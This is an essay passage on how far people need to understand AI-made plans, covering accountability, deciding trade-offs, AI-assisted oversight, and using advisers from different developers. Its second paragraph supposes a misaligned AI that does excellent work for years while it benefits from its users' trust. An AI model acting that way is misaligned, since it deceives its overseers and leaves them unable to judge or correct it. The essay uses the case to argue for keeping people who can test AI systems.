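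Suppose AI eventually writes and carries out plans better than people do. Insisting that people understand every plan would then waste money and sometimes lead to deaths, for example if a hospital kept a worse emergency procedure because its managers could understand it. Passengers are right to fly even though they don't understand jet engines. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts that some futures in which benevolent AI controls society could look like a utopia.

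Passengers can trust the engine partly because engineers understand it and investigators look into crashes. Similarly, someone has to find out whether an AI system plans well. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its users don't share, might do excellent work for years while it benefits from their trust. A long record of success is therefore weak evidence that a system is aligned, just as 30 years of flying was weak evidence that the Nimrod was safe. This is a strong reason to keep some people who can test AI systems. But it is the same objection as saying that the AI's work may be wrong, and it doesn't apply if the AI is reliable.

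Accountability still matters. If a health minister closes a hospital on a model's advice, patients will want to know why. If she can say only that the model has an excellent record, she hasn't given them a reason they can dispute. Voters could instead judge ministers by results and remove those who do badly. That works reasonably well for hospital waiting times, which voters can check every month, but badly for reactor accidents, which might not happen until long after the responsible minister has left office.

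People also have to decide what a good plan should achieve. A town might want both faster buses and cheap parking but have room for only one on its main street. Residents often don't know which they prefer until they see what they would have to give up for each. A model could predict their choice, but they might change their minds after hearing from a neighbour who can't drive. To decide, they need to understand the trade-off but not the traffic engineering. This is a good reason for residents to spend an evening debating the model's options, but only a weak reason for them to write the plan themselves.

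AI advisers could also make people better at overseeing institutions than they have ever been. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests, and requiring AI systems or their outputs to be understandable. A resident could ask a model what a 600-page environmental statement leaves out. A legislator with two assistants could have AI examine every new regulation, which no legislator has time to do today. Oversight with AI should be compared with how oversight actually worked before it. QinetiQ, for example, signed off BAE Systems' work without reading its reports.

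People would then have to oversee the advisers. Bainbridge described this problem in alarm systems, which monitor a plant better than people can, though someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. A second adviser helps if it makes different mistakes. If each of two advisers misses 10 per cent of serious flaws and their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent get past both. If they are copies of the same model, nearly 10 per cent might get past both. Institutions should therefore use advisers from different developers, and they will still need somebody who can judge which one is right when they disagree.

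How a person uses AI advisers may determine whether they strengthen her judgement or replace it. Boudreaux lays out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will accept whatever it gives him. A parliament could test whether this works by giving all its committee staff an AI adviser for a year and asking half of them to write down their own view of each bill before consulting it. All the staff would then look for planted flaws in a new bill, once with the adviser and once without.
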